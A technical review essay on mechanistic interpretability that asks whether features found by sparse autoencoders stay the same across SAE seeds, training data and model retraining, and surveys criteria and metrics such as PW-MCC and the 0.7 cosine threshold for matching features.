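# Criteria for strong mechanistic interpretability: do learned features keep their meaning across retraining and different training data?

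## What a feature is, and what can be retrained

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a neural network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers describe these computations in terms of "features", which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents internally. Their most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the internal states of the first.

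An SAE always produces a list of candidate features, but these may be facts about the network or by-products of the analysis. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early demonstration of SAEs on a language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked whether models consist of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, though they thought that the recurrence of features across models pointed to the former. "Strong mechanistic interpretability" has no settled definition, but it suits the more ambitious view that features belong to the model, or to the world it models, and not merely to one run of the SAE. Testing that view requires rerunning some part of the process and looking for the same features, and what the result means depends on which part was rerun.

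### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector at that layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Researchers often take an SAE's input vectors from the residual stream. A vector of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the *d* numbers.

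Most work with SAEs assumes that features correspond to directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) as an example, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak one, in which only some do. They cite enough counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as only a useful approximation.

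Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. The definition Elhage and colleagues had in mind while writing was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, but it does require reproducibility, since a property that only one network happened to learn would not qualify. They also considered two other definitions. Calling any function of the input a feature would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Requiring that humans understand the property would exclude anything chemists have not yet noticed, which a network that predicts protein structure may well represent. Barez and colleagues emphasise causation, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and also affects how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour.

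The obvious candidates for feature directions are single neurons, each of which is one coordinate of the activation vector. But many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in tiny networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions,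 but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning rarely active, they seldom interfere, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small errors.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two features lie on perpendicular neuron axes, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

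### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo superposition by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Its encoder turns the vector *x* into *n* latent activations *z*, where *n* is usually much larger than *d*. Its decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *x̂* of the original. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in a form equivalent to this:

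z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

*E* and *D* are matrices of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. Its row in *E* governs when it fires and how strongly, and its column in *D* is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The columns of *D* together form the dictionary. Many papers call the latents themselves "features", which obscures the fact that a latent, though always part of the SAE, may stand for a feature that isn't part of the network.

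Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of activation vectors (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues) to make a loss as small as possible. For an L1 SAE the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term is the squared reconstruction error, and the right term is the L1 sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so it doesn't provide a useful gradient for training. The L1 sum does, but training could lower it without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one. The penalty also pushes down the activations of latents that should be strongly active.

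The TopK SAE avoids the penalty. It computes a score for every latent, keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

With the TopK rule, the loss is the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. But the latents become dependent on one another, because even a latent with a fairly high score is inactive if *k* others score higher. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a TopK SAE on GPT-4o with *k* = 64. For the classification experiments, the researchers replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training so that they could compute each latent independently.

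The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million on GPT-4. Some latents die, meaning they stop firing altogether during training. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% died without countermeasures, and 7% died in their largest SAE with countermeasures. The researcher therefore largely sets the number of features in an SAE, and neither loss includes a term for meaning.

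### One vector through a small SAE

A case with two dimensions and three latents is small enough to work by hand. Shi and colleagues use three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Let these be the decoder columns and also the encoder rows, and set the constants to zero. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, so the activation vector is x = (2, 0).

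The encoder takes the dot product of *x* with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative values, which are interference, to zero, leaving z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), an exact reconstruction.

Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 gives the exact reconstruction a loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. If latent 1 fires at 1.8 instead, the squared error rises to 0.04 but the penalty falls to 0.72, for a total of 0.76. This is the lowest possible loss for this input, so minimizing the loss understates the feature by a tenth. A TopK SAE with *k* = 1 and the same directions would keep the full 2.

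Reconstruction can fail when features occur together. With feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1, the activation vector is (1.5, 0.866), and the encoder's three products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Without any penalty, latent 1 fires at 1.5 and latent 2 does not fire. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which has a squared error of 0.75 and omits feature 2. If all three features are equally strong, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder could distinguish that input from an empty one.

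### How a latent gets its label

A trained latent is only a pair of vectors. To find out what it represents, researchers look at the text on which it fires most strongly. An SAE may have millions of latents, so they use a language model to read the text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced this method for single neurons. GPT-4 was given snippets of text on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

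Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted this to SAEs. They ran each SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and collected 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each latent, with the activating tokens highlighted. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, wrote a label from these snippets, for about $200 per million latents. Labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss the latent's weaker activations, while labels based on examples spread evenly over the full range of activation strengths can be too vague to be useful.

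Three scores are common, and in each of them a language model works from the label:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is a correlation, with 0 at chance.
- Detection: the scorer decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a snippet.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent fires.

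The test sets can be small. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a form of detection with 14 snippets per latent: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activation, and two sampled in a way that favors strong activation.

A high score is weaker evidence than it looks. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it fires on every "stop" still scored well, because the test barely penalized overly broad labels. Scores also depend on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing only the random draw of example snippets. They estimated the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents, where anything under 0.5 counts as poor. On the small model Pythia-160M, the share was 0.18 for detection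 and about zero for simulation. Average scores held steady in most of their comparisons, so averages may still be usable where individual scores are not.

Passing a fuzzing test is poor evidence that a label is right, because one can pass without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. A rule that ignores the label and only checks whether the middle token of the snippet is marked outscored the language models on the same test items. The language models were probably not exploiting this cue, since they seldom followed it in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer.

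### Four things that can change

The label on an SAE latent depends on two training runs, one for the language model and one for the SAE. Each run has its own data and its own seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Researchers can therefore change any of four things, and "the feature did not replicate" means something different for each.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What it shows if the feature does not reappear |
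|---|---|---|
| SAE seed | The model, the SAE's data, its size and its sparsity rule | The feature depends on the random start of the SAE; another dictionary describes the same activations without it |
| SAE data | The model and the design of the SAE | The feature depends on the text that supplied the activations; the model may still represent it |
| Model seed | The model's architecture and training data, and the design of the SAE | The feature is particular to one trained model, or the new SAE missed it |
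| Model data or fine-tuning | The model's architecture and the design of the SAE; in fine-tuning, also the starting weights | The feature depends on what the model learned from, or the new SAE missed it |

An SAE seed test doesn't show whether a second model would learn the feature. A latent could appear in every SAE trained on one model because of a quirk unique to that model. Conversely, two models may both represent a property that an SAE learns only on some runs.

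The "or" in the two model rows is hard to remove because a retrained model normally needs a new SAE, so the comparison mixes differences between the models with differences between the SAEs. SAEs differ from seed to seed even on one unchanged model. If a feature is missing after retraining, the result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often that feature goes missing when only the SAE seed changes. Two models with different seeds may also represent the same feature along directions that look unrelated, whereas two SAEs on one model share a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply a random linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a functionally identical model with completely different axes. They count the residual stream among the spaces with no special axes.

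A feature can also seem to vanish without retraining if the test text changes. For one SAE with about 131,000 latents per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of latents never fired on their 10 million tokens of web text. On the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's own training data, the figure was 1%. Before attributing a missing feature to a different seed or training set, one has to check that the test text includes the kind of content that would activate it.

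## The conditions that have been proposed

### Four tests of a natural representation

Researchers argued about when a learned feature counts as real well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. One early list of conditions comes from LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, in the discussion of Kaj Sotala's *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety* (2015). In the comments on that post, one reader doubted that neural networks learn "natural" representations of the world. The commenter could not define the word, but gave four properties that a representation should have before anyone calls it natural:

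- It performs well on other datasets from the same domain.
- It transfers to new domains.
- It withstands changes to an image that are too small to see.
- It is "canonical", meaning that performance should suffer if a random invertible linear transformation of the features replaces them.

The transformation in the canonicality test replaces each feature with a weighted sum of all the original features, without losing information. If random mixtures of the features for cats, dogs and many other things serve the network as well as the original features do, then nothing singles out the feature labelled "cat".

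The commenter thought that every thoroughly analysed representation failed tests like these. Another participant answered that word embeddings had made progress on the first two. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to place images near the matching word vectors without showing it any cats. When it was later shown pictures of cats, it placed them near the vectors for "dog" and "cat". Someone else pointed out that the robustness test has no obvious counterpart in text, where a reader can see every change.

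Canonicality drew the most objections. Mixing units is harmless if the network's next step is linear, because that step's weights can undo the mixing, but mixing before a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The only invertible linear changes that can always be undone after ReLU without altering the result are reorderings and positive rescalings of the units, and neither changes what a unit represents. Pointwise nonlinearities therefore already favour individual units over mixtures of them.

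The commenter first narrowed the complaint to papers that interpret single hidden units and ignore the space that the whole layer spans. The commenter argued that such papers rely on something in the training procedure or in the noise of the data to pick out those units. The commenter then agreed with the point about nonlinearities and kept only what they called a much more minor objection, that someone should still explain why the favoured units are meaningful.

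That concession helps SAEs less than it helps neurons, since the residual stream has no special axes. Mixing the latents would ruin their sparsity, so they do have a preferred basis, but it comes from the SAE's own ReLU and penalty, or from its TopK rule. Latents would therefore pass the canonicality test almost regardless of the model. The LessWrong post *coordinate free interpretability theory* considers the data as another source of preferred coordinates, since an arbitrary mixing would destroy structure such as the nearness of two pixels. The drawback raised in the same discussion is that this brings in what people know about the data, when the aim was to find out what the network has learned.

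### From single directions to canonical sets

Elhage and colleagues favoured a definition under which sufficiently large networks must learn a feature reliably, a condition missing from the LessWrong list. A claim that a feature meets this condition is hard to refute, because its defender can always reply that a network without the feature was too small.

There is good evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent some properties as directions, but no number of successful examples can establish the strong version, which says that they represent everything that way. People who hold the strong version often also assume that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can grasp by looking at the inputs that activate it. If the strong version and this assumption were both true, a large enough dictionary of features would describe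 the model completely, and one could in principle check the model for safety by reading the list.

There are several reasons to doubt that picture, some raised by people who work on SAEs. A program that repeats an operation needs a counter, but the counter need not correspond to anything in the program's input. If a model has variables like that, no collection of text that activates them will explain them. A model may also encode knowledge without a direction that represents it. For example, a chess program can follow the rule that knights move in an L-shape through the interaction of many small parts, without any component that represents the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation.

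A third problem is that different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations. Suppose a model represents colored shapes with three color directions and three shape directions, all perpendicular and of length one, so that a red circle is the sum of "red" and "circle". An SAE could learn those six directions, with two latents firing at strength 1 for each object and an L1 penalty proportional to 2. It could also learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that a single latent fires at strength 1.41 and the penalty is proportional to 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every object exactly, so if the SAE has room for nine latents, the L1 penalty favors the nine, although the model uses six directions.

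The most demanding condition is that the dictionary as a whole be a canonical set of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes finding such a set as a common ambition in the field, and takes its definition from earlier work by Leask and colleagues. A canonical set is unique, meaning that no other set does equally well; complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing the model represents; and atomic, meaning that none of its features divides into smaller ones. A set can have some of these properties without the others. For example, if every training run found the nine colored-shape latents, the result would look unique and would cover every object, but the latents would not be atomic.

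Song and colleagues want researchers to report how far two SAEs agree when only the random seed differs, alongside the usual figures for reconstruction and sparsity. This is a weaker demand than a canonical set. They argue that reconstruction can't settle some choices, such as *k*, the number of latents a TopK SAE may use per input. Reconstruction always improves as *k* grows, whereas agreement between runs falls when *k* is too large or too small. Agreement also matters because teams share trained SAEs and their labels, so later projects inherit whatever was peculiar to one run. If a feature isn't well defined, the result of deleting it or steering with it (pushing activations along the feature's direction to change the model's behaviour) may be an artefact of the seed.

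Song and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that consistency is out of reach and SAE features are only a useful way of dividing things up. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) comes close to this view. It concludes that SAEs do not uncover a "universal" set of features, and recommends looking for useful categories in activation space, which can then be divided further. Song and colleagues reply that a practical division is more useful to science if it is stable. Another objection is that demanding stability would stifle exploration. They reply that a single run is fine for exploring, but that claims about causes or safety need more. They also accept that someone using an SAE once, on a fixed design, might do better to use their compute for longer training than for a second run, provided they report the missing check as a limitation.

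I find their weaker claim easier to accept than the ambition it serves.

### Two positions from 2026

The other 2026 proposals concern how researchers get from evidence to claims. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify which quantity they want to know, then which competing explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. The quantity is identifiable if all of those explanations give the same value for it. For example, training an SAE yields a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well. Researchers often want to claim that these directions correspond to a unique set of concepts, but good reconstruction does not establish that.

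If an autoencoder were trained only for reconstruction, one could mix its latents with any invertible transformation, undo the mixing in the decoder, and get the same loss. One solution might have one latent for speech and one for music, while an equally good solution blends the two across several latents. Sparsity rules out many of these mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. The label "speech" is therefore stable only if every equally good solution contains the same latent, apart from its position in the list and its scale.

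They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had established. This estimate is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which the field may use only by convention.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience and argues that every finding depends partly on how the researcher measured it, and that the choice to study a neuron, a feature or a circuit is itself a hypothesis. Evidence that a network contains some information does not show that the network uses it, and evidence that a part matters does not show what the part does. For example, a zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in its brain, but it recovers after permanent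 damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so it was a poor guide to the region's own function.

Hu and colleagues then recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions, including random seeds, and revisiting the original hypothesis if something else turns out to be stable. They cite *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which individual SAE features vary between runs while the subspaces they occupy recur. On this view, a failed replication may mean that the researcher chose too small a unit of analysis.

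### The argument from arbitrariness

Much of this depends on the argument that whatever changes with an arbitrary choice is not a fact about the model. For example, the seed of an SAE is not part of the model, so if a latent appears with one seed and not with another while the model stays the same, the model alone cannot account for the difference. Barbiero and colleagues make a general form of this argument, which Joshi and colleagues discuss: if two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and produce the same behaviour, any difference between the resulting explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of description.

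If a latent does not return when the SAE is retrained, its place in the dictionary is not a fact about the model alone, but the property it stands for could still be one. Suppose a model represents 100,000 properties and an SAE has room for 10,000. Two runs could learn different properties, all of which the model represents. Extra room does not remove the problem. In synthetic data where Song and colleagues knew the true features, SAEs with more latents than there were features recovered those features well but matched each other less closely, because several latents could fit the same feature well. How often a feature returns over many seeds depends on both the model and the method, but not on any single seed.

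The argument also works only for arbitrary choices, and the SAE's seed is the clearest case. Its training data is different. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Using the magnet is a choice, but the difference it reveals belongs to the filings. Similarly, an SAE trained on medical text may find latents that an SAE trained on computer code lacks, and the model may represent all of them. Data can also hide a distinction. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no analysis of those examples can separate them.

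The argument does not apply when the model's seed changes, because the model under study is then a different one. A feature can be real in one model and absent from another. Braun (2025) compares different solutions to a task whose items form a semantic hierarchy. The internal representations line up with the hierarchy in the solution that keeps them as small as possible, but preserve it only weakly in the solution that keeps the weights as small as possible. A finding that the first network represents the hierarchy would still be correct even though the second barely shows it.

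A feature that stays the same when an SAE is retrained is not necessarily a fact about the model. Two SAEs with different seeds still share a design and a loss, so both could produce the same artefact. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) warn that using the similarity of two SAEs as a sign of quality assumes that SAEs that agree have found the "true" features.

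Makelov and colleagues' own experiments give reasons for caution. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". One property that matters is which name comes first. At one point in the model, their SAEs split this two-way distinction into ten or more latents, each firing on a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common. When they changed the seed or the training data, the new latents resembled the earlier ones more than chance would predict. They also showed that the training objective itself can reward this splitting. In a simplified model with data drawn from two overlapping clouds of points, an SAE with many suitably random latents can reach a lower loss than one with a single latent per cloud, even with unlimited data. However, above-chance resemblance is a weak standard, and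 they allow that the two-way distinction may not belong to the best sparse description of the model.

SAEs can also consistently miss the same features, so agreement between them doesn't show that they have found all the features a model uses. GPT-2 Small represents both the repeated name and the other name at the same point, and both affect its answer. Over a wide range of SAE settings, Makelov and colleagues found clear latents for many of the other names but few for the repeated ones, which had slightly smaller vectors. As they shrank the larger vectors, more latents for the repeated names appeared.

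### Which claims need which conditions

Monitoring one fixed model requires the weakest conditions. The model and the SAE don't change, so another seed need not produce the same latents. The monitor does have to keep working on new text, which the LessWrong tests on other datasets and new domains check, and people must not be able to evade it by rewording a request. Joshi and colleagues list binary classification as a task that needs latents only up to an affine transformation (a linear mixing plus a shift), because a classifier fitted to the mixed latents can draw the same boundary. If the monitor relies on one latent because of its label, the label must also hold on the text the model processes in use. Fine-tuning changes the model, so developers have to test the monitor again afterward.

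A purely practical attitude is most defensible here. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen test tasks, whatever the status of the features. They reply that success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They point to classifiers built on SAE latents that failed when the data changed.

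Changing a model's behaviour requires stricter conditions than monitoring it. For steering, Joshi and colleagues suggest that identifying the subspace that holds a concept may be enough, even if the individual directions within it vary. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. Matching decoder directions is not enough to show that an edit would work the same way with another SAE, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also comparing the edits' effects on the output.

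Listing all of a model's features requires the full canonical set of conditions, or close to it. A safety auditor who claims to have read the whole list and found nothing dangerous needs the list to be complete and its entries to be fine enough that a harmless label doesn't cover a harmful part. Retraining the SAE can reveal that the first list was incomplete if a well-supported feature appears only in the second run. It can't establish that a list is complete, because both runs may miss the same features.

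A claim about models in general requires retraining the model, and the definition from Elhage and colleagues is the natural standard for it. Completeness is unnecessary for this claim, since a single feature could recur in every model even if most others did not. Agreement between SAEs trained on one unchanged model is only a baseline. The further claim that a feature belongs to the world the models describe requires evidence from outside the models. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the model's subject matter, to be tested with new data or experiments, because a model may make correct predictions through a mechanism that does not operate in nature.

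## How to tell whether two runs found the same feature

To say that a feature came back after retraining, we need a way to recognise it, and its position in the list of latents doesn't help. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose point out that shuffling the rows of an SAE's encoder and rearranging the columns of its decoder to match leaves the function it computes unchanged. Latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,041 in another, or to none.

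Scale is arbitrary too, unless training fixes the length of the decoder columns. Song and colleagues allow for both kinds of freedom in their definition of "strong feature consistency". Two dictionaries *A* and *A′* have it if

A′ = APD

Here *P* is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns of *A*, and *D* is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales each column separately. So each column of one dictionary is a multiple of exactly one column of the other. The multiple may be negative, so a direction and its opposite count as the same. This is lenient for an SAE with ReLU, because its latents never have negative activations, so a latent with a flipped direction pushes the reconstruction the opposite way.

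Two real training runs won't satisfy this definition exactly, so researchers measure how close they come.

### Matching two dictionaries

Researchers usually start by scaling every decoder column to length one, so that the dot product of two columns is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. They compute this for every latent in one SAE against every latent in the other, pair the latents up, then average the pairs' similarities or count the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

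The simplest way to pair them is to give each latent its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. Averaging the results gives the mean maximum cosine similarity:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

This rule lets several latents share one neighbour. One-to-one matching instead pairs each latent with at most one other, choosing the pairing with the largest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. For SAEs with 65,536 latents, the matching took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core processor.

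Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching:

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) max_σ Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_σ(i))|

The maximum is over all one-to-one pairings σ, so the order of the latents doesn't matter. The cosine removes the effect of their lengths, and the absolute value removes the effect of their signs. The score therefore reaches 1 exactly when the dictionaries are strongly consistent. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs of runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) calls a very similar score "decoder cosine similarity" and instead uses MCC to mean the average correlation between the activations of matched latents.

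A small example shows how the pairing rule changes the result. Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A's three latents have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75 to their nearest neighbours in B. The mean is 0.87, and all three count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. But B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.30 (swapping the partners of A1 and A2 would give 1.95). With this matching, the mean falls to 0.77 and only two of the three pairs meet the threshold.

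Which result is more useful depends on whether the reader wants to know if SAE B contains anything like A2 (it does) or if the two SAEs divide the space in the same way (they don't). A1 and A2 are both so close to B1 that their similarity to each other must be at least 0.72, so SAE A has two versions of roughly one direction.

The nearest-neighbour result also depends on which SAE the search starts from. Starting from B gives similarities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.77 and two shared latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions.

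Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, apply the threshold before pairing. They link any two latents whose similarity is at least 0.7, then count the most linked pairs they can choose without using a latent twice. They also report a stricter count, which keeps a pair only if neither latent has any other link. The example above has two pairs by the looser count and one by the stricter count, which drops B1's links to both A1 and A2.

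On real SAEs, the choice of matching rule has mattered less than the example suggests. Paulo and Belrose found that using nearest-neighbour instead of one-to-one matching left their share of common features almost unchanged. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two rules matched almost identical sets of features, with an intersection 0.978 times the size of their union. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute, so it is reasonable for comparing dozens of runs, provided someone checks a few of them with one-to-one matching.

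### The 0.7 rule

PW-MCC compares only decoder directions, so it misses any difference in when the latents fire. Paulo and Belrose initialize each latent's encoder and decoder to the same direction, but the two can diverge during training. They therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. A feature counts as shared if both matchings pair the same two latents and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

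Checking the encoder can catch mismatches that decoder similarity misses. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes a test on SAEs for vision models in which the decoder columns stay in place while the encoder rows move to other latents. Every matched pair then has a decoder similarity of exactly 1, so PW-MCC would be perfect, but the latents fire on the wrong parts of the images. When each latent's contribution was deleted, none of the 640 pairs had matching effects on the model's output.

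The 0.7 threshold is a convention. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and since 0.7 squared is 0.49, roughly half of each vector's squared length lies outside the other's direction. Song and colleagues found that decoder similarity tracks meaning. They generated a label for each latent and had a language model rate how similar the labels of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 1.7 for pairs with decoder similarities around 0.1 to 8.3 for the top group. But that group includes all pairs from 0.58 to 1, so the result can't show whether 0.7 is the right threshold.

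*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that as the threshold rises, the share of features that reliably reappear falls for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stays the same. A claim that one type is more stable than another therefore depends less on the choice of threshold than any particular percentage does.

A pair of latents can also have encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 without being interchangeable. In the experiments on vision models, two latents counted as having matching effects if the squared difference between the effects of deleting them was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's effect. In the three main settings, every pair that passed this test had both similarities above 0.7, though 3 of 1,259 weaker pairs passed in a preliminary setting. At the earliest layer tested, however, 208 of the 512 pairs with both similarities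 above 0.7 failed.

A formula from the same paper helps explain why. At the layer where the SAE sits, the relative squared difference between two latents' contributions is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where *c* is the decoder similarity, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across all tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall sizes. If the activations are identical, then ρ = 1 and r = 1, and a decoder similarity of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. Even the most favorable ratio, r = 0.7, only reduces it to 0.51. To get the error down to 0.25, *c* must be at least 0.87. The formula concerns the edited layer and not the model's final output, but a cutoff based on it predicted the outcome at the output wrongly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The 0.7 rule identifies latents that resemble each other, and someone who wants to swap one for the other needs a stricter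 rule.

### Comparing when latents fire

Cosine similarity requires both dictionaries to use the same coordinates, so it can't compare SAEs from separately trained models. Researchers can instead run both SAEs on the same inputs, record how strongly each latent fires on each token, and compute the Pearson correlation between each latent in one SAE and each latent in the other. They can then use these correlations to match latents in the same way. This works across models of different sizes, but if the models split text into different tokens, researchers also need to align the tokens.

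Matching features across training runs is an older idea than SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes how Li and colleagues matched the units of separately trained networks by correlation and found that some units had a single partner, while others corresponded only as groups.

Correlation has its own weaknesses. It is undefined for a latent that never fires on the test text, and for a rare latent it may depend on a handful of tokens. Two latents for different subjects can also correlate because those subjects tend to appear together. A threshold of 0.7 is no stricter for correlation than it is for directions. Suppose one latent fires on 1% of tokens and another fires on half of those tokens, both always at the same strength. Their correlation is 0.705, so they count as a match even though the second latent doesn't fire on half of the tokens where the first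 does.

Scores from different measures are not interchangeable. *Beyond SAEs* compares three runs of a ReLU SAE on CLIP, a model of images and text. When latents were matched by decoder direction, the average decoder similarity was 0.53, the average correlation of activations was 0.42, and the average similarity of the latents' activation patterns across 50,000 images was 0.60. Matching by those activation patterns instead changed each score by 0.03 or less, so the choice of score mattered far more here than the choice of matching. Peng and colleagues also found that, on one model, 73% of a small SAE's latents had a match in every larger SAE by direction, but only 60% did by correlation.

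### How many reruns are enough

A single rerun shows only whether a feature came back once. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* defines a feature's stability as the probability that it reappears in an independently trained SAE. The researchers train *N* more SAEs and estimate stability as the fraction in which the feature reappears. If the seeds are independent, the number of reappearances follows a binomial distribution.

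A few reruns give only a rough estimate of how often a latent reappears. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, so each latent in one of them had eight chances to reappear. If a latent reappears in all eight, the natural estimate of its rate is 1, but a latent with a true rate of 0.63 would also reappear in all eight about 2.5% of the time, because 0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025. The exact 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.63 to 1. By the same reasoning, a latent that never reappears in eight reruns could still have a true rate as high as 0.37.

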